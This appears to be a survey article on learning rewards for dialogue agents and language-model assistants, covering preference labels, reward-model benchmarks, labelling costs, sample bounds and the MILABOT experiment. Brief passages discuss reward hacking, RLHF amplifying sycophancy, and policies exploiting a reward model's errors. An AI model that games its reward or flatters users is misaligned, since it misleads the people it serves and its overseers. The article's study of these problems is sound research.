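If many annotators judged this pair and 77% chose the confirmation, a score difference of 1.2 would fit their labels best, and the average loss could not fall below 0.54. If each annotator in Anthropic's data was right about 76% of the time, a model that fitted the labels perfectly would score typical pairs about 1.15 apart, however large the real difference in quality.

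The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the example, scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.8. The labels therefore determine the difference between the scores of two replies to the same conversation, but not the zero point, which could differ between conversations. A score of 2.0 does not mean that a reply is good, or that it is better than a reply that scored 1.5 in another conversation.

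This does no harm when an assistant is trained on single replies, because all the candidates answer the same conversation and share its zero point. It can matter when designers add up scores over several turns, because a higher zero point would add a bonus for every turn and favour longer conversations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) scores each reply given the conversation so far and takes the average, which removes the bonus for length. Averaging does not help if the zero point varies between conversations, because the agent's early replies partly determine which conversation it is in later. In practice, one network produces all the scores, so the zero points are unlikely to vary at random, but nothing in the loss keeps them equal.

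### Comparisons or ratings?

One argument for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently. A strict annotator's 4 may mean the same as a generous annotator's 6, and the step from 3 to 4 may be larger than the step from 6 to 7, so it makes little sense to add up such ratings over a dialogue, as reinforcement learning does. Neither problem affects the order in which one person ranks two dialogues.

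*Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, 2012) made this argument well before language-model assistants existed. It used conversations in which one person listened attentively to another. Annotators read each conversation and rated from 1 to 7 how well they would have felt heard. The method uses only the order of the ratings and looks for a reward function that ranks the conversations the same way. A program can derive pairwise comparisons from the ratings, so nobody had to make them by hand, and 700 rated conversations yielded 149,515 pairs.

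Sugiyama and colleagues compared this method with one that used the ratings themselves as rewards and one that imitated only highly rated conversations. Of the three, theirs agreed best with the preferences of an annotator whose ratings it had not been trained on. The two annotators agreed on only 63% of pairs, which left little room to do better. The comparison used only recorded conversations, and nobody talked to the resulting agent.

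Comparisons also lose information. If both replies are terrible, the annotator still has to pick one, and the label is the same as if both had been excellent. A pair of low ratings would show that both were bad. Comparisons are also awkward for whole calls, since someone who phones to book a table has one conversation and nothing to compare it with. An outside annotator can compare two transcripts, but *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as prohibitively expensive at scale, because long conversations may differ in small ways at many turns.

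*Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a small assistant trained first on scores for single replies and then on comparisons between replies. Its score on MultiChallenge, a test of conversations with several turns, rose from 44.4 to 47.7 in the first stage and to 55.1 in the second. On the more general Arena-Hard V2, it rose from 60.2 to 66.6 and then to 73.8. The comparisons seem to have helped, but they came second and used additional data, so these results don't show which kind of label works better.

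*PaTaRM* (2025), by contrast, suggests that a reward model can output absolute scores without losing accuracy. Its model learned to score one reply at a time, yet when the researchers had it choose between two, the 14-billion-parameter version reached 89.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the highest score in the comparison. The method derives its training signal from preference data, however, so the result doesn't show whether annotators should give absolute scores.

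### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

According to *BaseReward* (2025), developers typically build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-word predictor with a linear layer that outputs the reward, then training the model on preference pairs. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) calls these discriminative reward models and distinguishes them from generative ones, which write out a judgement as text. Some generative models are trained specifically to judge, while others are general language models given a suitable prompt. A generative model's choice can depend on which reply comes first, so the benchmark presents every pair in both orders and averages the results.

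These models have become very accurate on short exchanges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its best model scores 97.8% on RewardBench. It also reports that its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 70.9% over seven benchmarks, about the same as the group's earlier models with 27 billion. Scores were about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench built from new prompts written by people.

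Part of that drop comes from the format, since most of the 1,865 cases in RewardBench 2 have one good reply and three worse ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). A model that picks the better of two replies 90% of the time would pick the good reply over all three worse ones only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Another weakness is that a single score has to cover everything people care about in a reply. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) found that reward models often do poorly at capturing preferences on several dimensions.

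Long conversations are harder to judge, and there are fewer tests of them. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one such test, built from 118 courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, some real and some simulated, each with six sessions. The reward model receives a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current one, and the latest turns. It must then choose the counsellor's original reply over one that a language model wrote with a deliberate but subtle fault, such as judging the client. Three licensed practitioners chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of a sample of 200 pairs.

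The 16 reward models in the study, none newer than 2025, were right on 65% to 86% of pairs. When they had to rank the original reply above four faulty ones, they succeeded 40% to 73% of the time. Most of this drop is expected because a model must get four comparisons right instead of one. The model with the best pairwise score, 86.5%, would succeed 56% of the time if its errors were independent, and it did so 67% of the time. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the drop that pairwise tests may overestimate how well reward models would do in realistic conditions.

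A comparison with the Skywork results is more worrying. Five of the Skywork models appear in both papers:

| Skywork-Reward-V2 model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PRMB, pairs | PRMB, one against four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4% | 84.1% | 73.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.7% | 78.2% | 83.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.4% | 75.5% | 82.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.3% | 68.3% | 80.5% | 54.5% |
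| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2% | 61.3% | 76.0% | 48.3% |

The four Qwen models rank in the same order on every test. The Llama model scores highest of the five on both general benchmarks but lowest on counselling, below a model less than a tenth of its size. A developer who chose a reward model for counselling by its RewardBench score would therefore have picked the worst of the five.

PRMB's good replies all come from the original cases, and its bad ones come from language models instructed to include a fault, so a reward model could gain or lose points by favouring one style of writing. Even so, some of the errors form a plausible pattern. The six leading models did best on pairs where the fault was a counsellor's misbehaviour (85.8%) and worst where it was harm from the treatment itself, such as the client losing hope (79.4%). The top-ranked model's accuracy rose from 75.8% early in the treatment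 to 81.2% near the end, so later sessions were not always harder.

The usual training data may explain some of the difficulty with long conversations. Li and colleagues observe that most preference pairs consist of a single turn, or of several turns that are identical until the last reply. Any score the model gives the shared part cancels when one conversation's score is subtracted from the other's. The model can therefore learn from the labels which last reply suits the conversation, but little about whether the agent handled the earlier turns well.

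Li and colleagues generated pairs of conversations that differ at every turn. They took the opening of a real conversation and had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, continue it twice, playing both user and assistant for up to five turns. In one continuation, a hidden change to each instruction made the assistant's reply slightly worse. They produced about 31,000 pairs this way, without human labels, and added them to 73,000 ordinary pairs.

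They trained one reward model on the combined data and another on the ordinary pairs alone. Each model then chose the best of two, four or eight replies from a small assistant at every turn of a three-turn conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations guided by the model trained with the extra data, generally by a wider margin when there were more replies to choose from. The extra data did not reduce accuracy on single turns. But Gemini had also written the extra training pairs, so the reward model may partly have learned to match Gemini's judgements, and they did not collect human preferences between the conversations.

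## Why do labels become costly as the description of a dialogue grows richer?

Li and colleagues had Gemini write their extra training pairs because human comparisons of long conversations cost too much. A rough budget for human labels looks like this:

$$\text{cost} = B \times n \times (m\,p + h)$$

A developer collects $m$ labels for each of $n$ dialogues at a price of $p$ per label, and pays $h$ per dialogue for people to measure features that the system did not log, as Walker did with the recordings of ELVIS. The developer repeats this $B$ times because the task or the agent has changed. With 500 dialogues, three labels each at 50 cents, and a dollar of hand measurement per dialogue, one round costs \$1,250.

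A richer description mainly raises $n$, because each extra feature needs data to estimate its weight. It also raises $h$ if only a person can measure the new features. Developers also tend to want richer descriptions for longer and more varied conversations, which take more time to label and cause more disagreement.

### What one label costs

Quick judgements of short texts are cheap. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid crowd workers \$416 to label 5,000 German TikTok comments, or 8.3 cents each. The workers answered two yes-or-no questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Some comments went to several workers, so there were 8,150 judgements in total, at about 5 cents each. Based on the hours paid, each judgement took between 11 and 12 seconds.

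Banerjee and colleagues use a much higher price, \$1.30, for one human preference label. They derive it from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), in which crowd workers tried to get an AI assistant to produce harmful replies. The workers earned at least \$60,000 in total, which works out to \$1.54 for each of the 38,961 conversations in the paper, or \$1.33 for each of the roughly 45,000 in the public release. Banerjee and colleagues chose \$1.30 as a cautious figure, and their conclusions hold at any price from \$1.00 to \$1.60. The estimate leaves out recruitment and management.

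For \$1.30, a worker held a whole conversation and then rated the attempt from 0 to 4. At \$15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time, \$1.30 pays for about five minutes, and most of that time probably went into the conversation. The price was higher than 8 cents partly because the worker had to produce the dialogue as well as label it. A developer who already has logged dialogues should pay less than \$1.30 per label, unless the dialogues are long or the labellers need special knowledge.

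Length alone can account for much of the difference in cost. *CrowdAgent* (2025) lists several pricing schemes from commercial platforms and earlier research. One charges 1.5 cents for a simple item. Another charges 11 cents for every 50 tokens (words or parts of words), so labeling a 600-token conversation costs \$1.32, and the price doubles if the conversation is twice as long.

Longer texts can also make labels less accurate. In *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), four annotators recorded users' preferences from 288 multi-turn dialogues and from the same number of examples in a shorter format. They took 4.08 hours on average to label the dialogues, or 51 seconds per dialogue, and got 73% of them exactly right. They took 2.92 hours to label the shorter examples, with 84% accuracy. A developer who labels whole dialogues may therefore pay more for each label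 and need more labels to make up for the errors.

Prices for trained labellers vary widely:

- *TRACER* paid annotators with about a year's experience 50 yuan an hour, roughly \$7.
- *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) paid language-technology experts \$5 for every ten dialogues. For each dialogue they gave an overall rating and ratings on ten separate qualities. Five experts rated every dialogue, which comes to \$2.50 per dialogue at that rate. The students who produced the dialogues received about 67 cents for each.
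- *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) paid £0.41 for each text that three crowd workers labelled. It warns that experts would be costly to use at scale because few are available.
- Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume \$100 for an expert's annotation. The 600 examples behind one model that writes database queries would then have cost \$60,000, against \$360 for the computing. The \$100 is a guess, but even at a tenth of it the data would cost about 17 times as much as the computing.

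Buying preference data in bulk is also expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about \$500,000 as small. The data typically arrives in weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches because of quality problems. Conversations with several turns are harder to label because the labeller needs a working model to talk to. Some developers would prefer that the person who writes a prompt does not also judge the replies, in case they favour flattery, but then the conversation has to wait for the judge.

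### How the number of labels grows with the number of features

When El Asri and colleagues regressed ratings on discounted feature counts, they also proved how accurate the resulting rewards are. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, and that $n$ dialogues have scores. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r_{\text{true}}(s) - r_{\text{learned}}(s)\right)^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_M}{\lambda_m} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2\left(d + 2\sqrt{d \ln\frac{9}{\delta}} + 2\ln\frac{9}{\delta}\right)}{n} + o\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

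The left side is the average squared gap between the true and the learned reward of a state. On the right, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the scores, and the last term shrinks faster than $1/n$. When $d$ is large, $d$ outweighs the other two terms in the bracket, so the error is roughly $\sigma^2 d/n$ times the factor in front. Keeping the error the same therefore takes twice as many scored dialogues if the number of features doubles, and four times as many if the standard deviation of the noise doubles.

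The factor $\lambda_M/\lambda_m$ depends on the features. Its denominator, $\lambda_m$, is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\mu(h)\mu(h)^\top$, the matrix that the regression inverts. It is small if some feature or combination of features is almost always near zero in the scored dialogues. Suppose a feature is 1 when the caller hangs up and 0 otherwise, and callers hang up in one call out of 50. Without discounting, $\lambda_m$ can then be at most 0.02, which by itself makes the factor up to 50 times larger. This happens because only about ten of 500 scored calls contain any evidence about hanging up. Two features that nearly always occur together, like the caller's corrections and the agent's repeated questions, also make $\lambda_m$ small.

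El Asri and colleagues tested the theory on 50 artificial decision problems with 100 states each. They generated sequences of about 100 steps by choosing actions at random, and scored each sequence by its true return, which lay between 0 and 10, plus some noise. They then rounded the score to a whole number, as a person filling in a form would. When the noise had a standard deviation of one point, policies trained on the learned rewards approached the best possible policy as the number of scored sequences rose from 100 to 1,000. With 500 sequences, raising the noise from zero to five points made the policies worse and the results more varied between problems. According to the bound, offsetting five points of noise instead of one would take 25 times as many scores. Rounding to whole numbers does little harm, because it adds a variance of only 1/12.

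### A worked example

Suppose the noise variance and the factor are both 1, and the developer wants a squared error of 0.05, so that a typical reward is off by about 0.22. Keeping only the leading term gives $d/n = 0.05$, so the developer needs 20 labels per feature. The table applies this to three descriptions of a dialogue. The technician system had nine states, and the appointment system had about 80. The third description is an invented one that records whether each of six details is empty, filled or confirmed, and whether the speech recogniser rejected the last utterance, which gives $3^6 \times 2 = 1{,}458$ states with one reward each.

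| Features | Labels, leading term only | Cost at \$1.30 | Labels with the 95% confidence terms | Fewest labels for the guarantee to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 180 | \$234 | 660 | 400 |
| 80 | 1,600 | \$2,080 | 2,620 | 4,600 |
| 1,458 | 29,160 | about \$37,900 | 32,800 | 109,000 |

The last two columns restore some of what the simplification leaves out. The bound holds with 95% probability only if the bracket includes its other two terms, which matter most when there are few features. The proof also requires at least $6\rho^2 d\ln(9d/\delta)$ scored dialogues, where $\rho$ measures how extreme the counts of a single dialogue can be. The table uses the smallest possible value, $\rho = 1$, and the guarantee for 1,458 features still requires at least about 109,000 labels, which would cost \$142,000.

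The example also sets the factor $\lambda_M/\lambda_m$ to 1, which is optimistic when some states are rare. It concerns the reward, but developers care about the policy, so El Asri and colleagues give a second bound for the loss from following a policy trained on the learned reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, that bound is at least 400 times larger, partly because a return sums many rewards.

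These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer labels may be enough in practice. Ratings on a scale from −1 to 1, like those for the technician system, cannot have a noise variance near 1. The example is more useful for showing how the number of labels grows than for estimating how many are needed.

The number of features also tends to grow with the data. In the appointment experiment, a program built the states by dividing measures such as the number of turns into ranges. It produced an average of 48.5 states from 500 scored dialogues, 71.8 from 1,000 and 79.5 from 1,500. Tripling the number of scores therefore cut $d/n$ only from 0.097 to 0.053, whereas keeping the original 48.5 states would have cut it to 0.032. The finer states presumably described the dialogues better, but they offset a good part of the benefit of the extra scores.

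### One label each, or several?

A developer who can afford 1,000 labels could put one on each of 1,000 dialogues or four on each of 250. Averaging four independent labels divides the labellers' noise variance by four, but there are also only a quarter as many dialogues, so $\sigma^2 d/n$ stays the same. Repeating labels is worse if some of the noise comes from the dialogue itself, for example from something that mattered to the caller but isn't recorded in the features. It is better if dialogues are expensive to collect, because the developer needs fewer of them.

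A wrong label in test data distorts every comparison that uses it. Hakimi and colleagues therefore gave each of their 1,200 test comments three to six labels, but only one to each of their 3,800 training comments.

Labeling a pair more than once can add some information, since a pair on which all annotators agree probably has a clearer winner. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this agreement to train reward models, and it matched the final RewardBench score of the usual Bradley-Terry method with about 30% fewer preference pairs. But measuring agreement requires at least two labels per pair, so 700 pairs need at least 1,400 labels, while 1,000 pairs labeled once need only 1,000. Cheaper signs of a strong preference did not work as well. Annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred a reply raised the score by only 0.6 points, which chance could explain, and the time they took to answer did not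 help.

### Why tables of combinations are worse

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each extra feature adds one weight, which takes about 20 more labels to learn in the example. Many dialogue systems instead gave every combination of features its own state, and every state its own reward. With $k$ yes-or-no features, there are $2^k$ combinations, so each new feature doubles the number of labels needed.

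| Yes-or-no features | Weighted sum: labels | Table: states | Table: labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 | 64 | 1,280 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 | about 21 million |

A table does have the advantage that it can represent a correction that annoys callers only after a previous correction, whereas a plain weighted sum subtracts the same amount for both. But a dialogue's rating gives no evidence about states the dialogue never reached. A six-turn call passes through about six states, so covering 1,024 states even once takes at least 171 calls, and far more in practice because most calls go through the same common states. If the scored calls miss even one state, $\lambda_m$ is zero and the bound is useless. Regularisation will still produce a reward for that state, usually zero, but that reward comes from the regularisation penalty rather than from callers' ratings.

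Designers responded by merging states. The restaurant system that El Asri and colleagues simulated in 2013 asked for three details: location, price and type of food. Recording whether each one was empty, filled or confirmed would take 27 states. The researchers recorded only how many details were in each condition, which took ten. They simulated 2,300 dialogues but fitted their rewards to only 600, because a real project would struggle to collect 2,300 scored dialogues.

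Merging states saves labels but can hide differences that callers care about. The technician system, for example, used the same final state for wanted and unwanted appointments. The bound does not cover this kind of error because it assumes that the features are sufficient.

A language model has too many possible states to list in a table. Pan and colleagues point out that if the state is the text so far, the number of possible states is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 100 tokens, that is about $10^{470}$. A reward model therefore has to score almost every conversation by its resemblance to others.

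### Features that nobody can measure during a call

Some of the features that best explain users' ratings are unavailable when the agent is in service. One is task completion, which a working service cannot check because only the caller knows the goal (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2014, *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference*). A service could count the details that the caller confirmed, but callers sometimes confirm mistakes. For example, some users of one appointment system booked times that were marked as busy in their assigned calendars. The service cannot check the number of recognition errors either.

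El Asri and colleagues proposed a way to use task completion where it is available, in a set of scored experimental dialogues, and then do without it:

1. Divide the scored dialogues into those that completed the task and those that did not. If both groups contain the same final state, split it into a "completed" and a "failed" version.
2. With these extra states, use reward shaping to fit rewards to the scores. Then learn a policy and the value $\dot{Q}(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$.
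3. Do the same with the original states, which contain no information about completion. This gives a reward $R(s,s')$ for each transition and values $Q(s,a)$.
4. In service, give the agent the reward $R(s,s') + \dot{Q}(s,a) - Q(s,a)$.

The difference between $\dot{Q}$ and $Q$ corrects for what the agent cannot observe. Suppose calls ended with the right restaurant more often when the agent checked the food type. The original states are the same whether or not the restaurant is right, so $Q$ undervalues the check. $\dot{Q}$ accounts for whether the restaurant is right, so the correction gives the agent a larger reward for checking.

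El Asri and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 simulated restaurant dialogues, which they scored with a formula. They fitted the rewards to between 50 and 1,300 dialogues and checked how well the resulting returns ranked the rest, repeating this 150 times. With 200 dialogues, ordinary shaping reached its best rank correlation, 0.85, and shaping with the completion states reached 0.86. The corrected reward was no better than ordinary shaping below about 300 dialogues, but it kept improving and reached 0.87 with 1,300. Above 700, it beat shaping with the completion states, which the researchers attribute to dialogues in which the agent understood only some of the details. With the completion states, these dialogues count simply as failures, while the correction also penalises the actions that left them stuck.

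The gain is small for the number of labels required. At \$1.30 each, going from 200 scored dialogues to 1,300 would cost \$1,430 and raise the correlation by 0.02 over ordinary shaping. The formula's scores also lacked the noise of human ratings, and the paper did not test whether the corrected reward trains a better policy. Since the method needs dialogues with assigned tasks, it cannot learn from the logs of a working service, even if many customers leave ratings.

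### When the task or the agent changes

A new domain can make old labels useless, as it would for Su and colleagues' success classifier. Ultes and colleagues avoided this by using features that do not depend on the task.

A new policy is harder to avoid, because training is meant to produce one. Pan and colleagues explain that as the policy changes, it reaches states further from the labelled ones, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Lambert therefore advises developers to collect preferences on replies from the model they are training, or from a close relative. Data that arrives before the developer is ready to use it can become outdated. Meta collected preference data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. If the developer in the worked example had to label 1,600 dialogues afresh at each of 14 stages, the bill for 80 features would rise from \$2,080 to \$29,120. In practice, older labels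 keep some of their value, so the increase would probably be smaller.

### Do pretrained models need fewer labels?

All these calculations assume that the learner starts out knowing nothing about the features. A pretrained language model has already learned from text to give "that's not what I asked for" and "no, the other one" similar vectors, so a label on one is also evidence about the other. If the vectors already separate good replies from bad ones, the reward model only has to find the direction that separates them, which might take few labels.

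At 20 labels per feature, the bound gives 81,920 labels for the 4,096 numbers that LLaMA 7B computes for each reply. This bound applies to ordinary least squares, which leaves all 4,096 weights equally free to vary. With regularisation, the number of labels needed depends more on how many directions the vectors vary substantially in, which can be far fewer than 4,096.

There is good evidence that pretrained vectors contain much of the information needed to predict preferences. *Probing Preference Representations* tested how well preferences can be predicted from a model's internal vectors. On the easier version of the test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general assistant, reached 75.2%, and a reward model built on the same network with large-scale preference data reached 79.6%. The preference data added only 4.4 points. However, the test uses labelled examples to read the vectors, so a developer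 with no labels would not get 75.2%.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) uses no human labels. It leaves a pretrained model of images and text unchanged and trains only a small reward layer of a few thousand weights on top. With a 32-billion-parameter model underneath, the method beat GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, by 6.6 points on one test of reward models and matched it on two others. Training took about a thousandth of the computing needed to adjust the whole network. But the choice of training comparisons determines what the reward favours, so developers still have to decide what counts as better. The tests also concern replies about images, which may be easier to judge than how well a long conversation served its user.

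Training the assistant itself is another matter. Banerjee and colleagues trained three pretrained models on human preference pairs with a method that adjusts the assistant directly, without a separate reward model. They then had a language model compare the results with reference answers. For one of the three, Qwen-2.5-7B, they measured the effect of the number of human labels on summaries in detail:

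| Human preference pairs | Cost at \$1.30 | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$0 | 41% |
| 76 | \$100 | 33% |
| 307 | \$400 | 21% |
| 769 | \$1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | \$3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | \$7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | \$13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | \$15,600 | 53% |

The model needed about 6,000 pairs to recover its original performance. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small set of examples damages an ability the model already has, and that improving the ability takes more data. The other two models could hardly summarise at first. Up to 769 pairs barely helped them, but 10,000 helped a great deal. A few hundred pairs from the best human dataset also barely changed the helpfulness of any of the three models.

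These results are consistent with the evidence for pretrained features. Banerjee and colleagues changed how the network writes, whereas a small reward layer on an unchanged network has only a few thousand weights to learn and cannot damage what the network already does. A developer may therefore be able to fit a usable reward model with too few labels to train the assistant directly. However, *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) describes the cost of human preferences as a serious bottleneck in training reward models, even when a pretrained language model supplies the features.

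Pretrained features also cannot supply information that is missing from the transcript. If a satisfied caller and one who gave up correcting the agent leave identical transcripts, the network computes the same vector for both, so adding labels will not separate them.

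## What happens when an agent is trained on a learned reward?

When a policy is trained on a reward model, each update changes the conversations that the reward model scores next, so training forms a loop. Walker ran this loop once for ELVIS, using 219 recorded calls to produce one new policy. Later systems repeat it thousands of times, so there are many more chances for training to reinforce replies that the reward model scores too highly.

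The conversations can come from a simulator, from the logs of an older policy, or from users, who then have to put up with a half-trained agent.

### How a score changes the policy

A value-based method estimates $Q(h, a)$, the return the agent can expect if it gives reply $a$ after dialogue $h$ and chooses well from then on. The agent then gives the reply with the highest estimate. Q-learning, a common version, corrects the estimate after each turn:

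$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow Q(h,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a') - Q(h,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the turn, $h'$ is the dialogue after the user's answer, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the restaurant agent estimates that checking the food type is worth 5. It checks, receives the usual penalty of 1, and reaches a point where its best next reply is worth 14. Without discounting, this suggests the check was worth 13, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the estimate moves from 5 to 5.8.

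A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of replies directly. In REINFORCE, a classic version, the change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta \propto R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes reply $a$ more likely, and the return $R$ scales the step in that direction. A reply from a conversation that scored 4 is weighted four times as heavily as one from a conversation that scored 1. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, replies with low weights tend to become less likely.

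When the agent learns from logged conversations, the method must also correct for differences between the new policy and the old one that produced the replies. It multiplies the update for each reply by the new policy's probability of that reply divided by the old policy's. A full correction would also include the ratios for all earlier turns, but if each ratio were 3, ten turns would multiply the update by 59,049. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses only the current turn's ratio, which biases the updates but makes them much steadier.

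Q-learning suits an agent with a short list of possible replies, since it has to compare them all. A language model can write almost anything, so developers usually train it with policy gradients. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

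where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. The KL divergence is 0 if the two policies are the same and grows as they separate. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model confirms the food type 10% of the time and immediately books a table 90% of the time, and the reward model gives confirming a score of 2.0 and booking a score of 0.8. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy confirms 27% of the time. At $\beta = 5$, it confirms 98% of the time. The penalty is meant to keep the agent to replies that the reward model can score reliably.

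### The Alexa Prize experiment

In 2016, Amazon announced a university competition to build a socialbot, a program that chats about films, sport, politics and other popular topics through the company's Echo speakers. Serban and colleagues at the University of Montreal entered an agent called MILABOT. In the summer of 2017, members of the public talked to it and could score each conversation from 1 to 5 afterward.

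MILABOT had 22 response generators. Some filled in templates or looked up facts, and others were neural networks that wrote replies or retrieved them from sources such as Reddit. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the candidates included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", a fact about the names for male and female rabbits, and "bye doggie". Certain replies, such as the answer to a question about the agent's name, took priority automatically. Otherwise the policy chose a reply using 1,458 features of the dialogue and each candidate, including averaged word vectors, the words the candidate shared with the dialogue, and the generator that produced it. Serban and colleagues left out the speech recogniser's confidence so that no policy could outperform the others just by handling recognition errors better.

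Serban and colleagues collected 199,678 ratings through Mechanical Turk. Workers saw up to four utterances from a real conversation and rated the appropriateness of four candidate replies from 1 to 5. The workers often overrated generic replies that would fit almost any conversation. One such reply is acceptable, but a conversation full of them is tedious, so the researchers lowered some labels. For four generators that mostly produced generic replies, they changed every 5 to a 4, and they took a point off replies made up entirely of very common words. They chose the size of these corrections by judgement, much as designers choose the weights in a hand-written reward.

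A neural network trained on the ratings predicted held-out ratings with a rank correlation of 0.38. A policy that always chose the reply with the highest predicted rating averaged 2.63 on held-out ratings, compared with 2.25 for a rule-based policy that used Amazon's question-answering service when it could and a template otherwise. Even so, workers had rated about 46% of the trained policy's choices poor or very poor.

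Serban and colleagues also fitted a reward model to users' final scores, because a worker's rating of one reply may be a poor measure of a user's opinion of the whole conversation. They had only 4,340 scored dialogues, so they used linear regression on 23 features. The model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.19 with held-out scores and a mean squared error of 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always guessing the average. The data also left out users who quit without giving a score, who were probably less satisfied than the rest.

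They trained another policy by Q-learning in a simulator, which worked like this:

1. Start with a recorded conversation, up to something the user said.
2. Let the policy choose one of the candidate replies.
3. Use the model of crowd ratings to compute the reward, on a scale from −2 for a very poor reply to 2 for an excellent one.
4. Predict what kind of thing the user will say next. The prediction covers the type of utterance (such as a greeting or a personal question), its tone, and whether it is generic, which gives 60 combinations.
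5. Jump to a random recorded conversation whose last utterance is of the predicted kind, and repeat.

The topic could therefore change from rabbits to politics between turns. But the simulator didn't have to generate any text, and every user message given to the policy came from a real user. The discount factor was at most 0.5, so a reward three turns ahead counted for an eighth of its value or less.

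The table gives users' average scores in three live tests, with 95% margins. In each test, the system assigned users to policies at random.

| Policy | Source of reward | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | none | 2.86 ± 0.22 | | |
| Highest predicted rating | crowd ratings | 2.80 ± 0.21 | | |
| Value-based, from logs | predicted user scores | 2.74 ± 0.21 | | |
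| Policy gradient, from logs | predicted user scores | 2.84 ± 0.23 | | |
| Policy gradient, from logs | users' own scores | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |
| Q-learning, in simulation | predicted crowd ratings | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |

The policy trained only to predict crowd ratings lost its advantage over the rules when tested with real users, though Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) note in *The Bottleneck Simulator* that it was not significantly worse either. Crowd workers rated single replies and users rated whole conversations, so a policy can improve on one rating without improving on the other. Neither policy trained on predicted user scores beat the rules, which is not surprising because the model used to predict those scores was inaccurate.

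The policy trained in simulation did best in the first test, where about 200 people scored each policy. Its lead was statistically significant by a one-tailed test, but its lead over the rules would fall just short of significance by a two-tailed one. In the second test it scored lower than its closest rival, the policy trained on users' own scores, and in the third the two scored about the same. Combining the differences between these two policies across the three tests, weighted by precision, gives −0.01 ± 0.13, so there is no evidence that either was better overall. Serban and colleagues suggest that the users had changed. The first test took place in the summer holidays, when more children may have been using the system, and later users may have expected more after trying other teams' socialbots.

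It is also unclear whether the learned reward explains the good result in the first test. In simulation, the Q-learning policy did no better on the reward it was trained to maximise than the policy that simply chose the highest predicted rating, with average returns of −6.54 and −6.46 respectively. However, the Q-learning policy chose fewer generic templates and more facts and questions. In the first live test, its utterances contained 1.98 noun phrases on average, against 1.75 for the highest-rating policy and 1.05 for the rules. Users may have preferred these more specific replies, even though the reward model scored the two learned policies about the same overall.

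### Why can an accurate reward model mislead an agent?

Besides taking the agent away from dialogues like the labelled ones, training favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start with the simplest case. Suppose a reply's score is its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. The expected quality of a reply with score $s$ is then

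$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the errors in the learned reward vary as much as the true quality of the replies, choosing replies with higher scores improves quality by only half as much as the scores suggest. A reply that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average.

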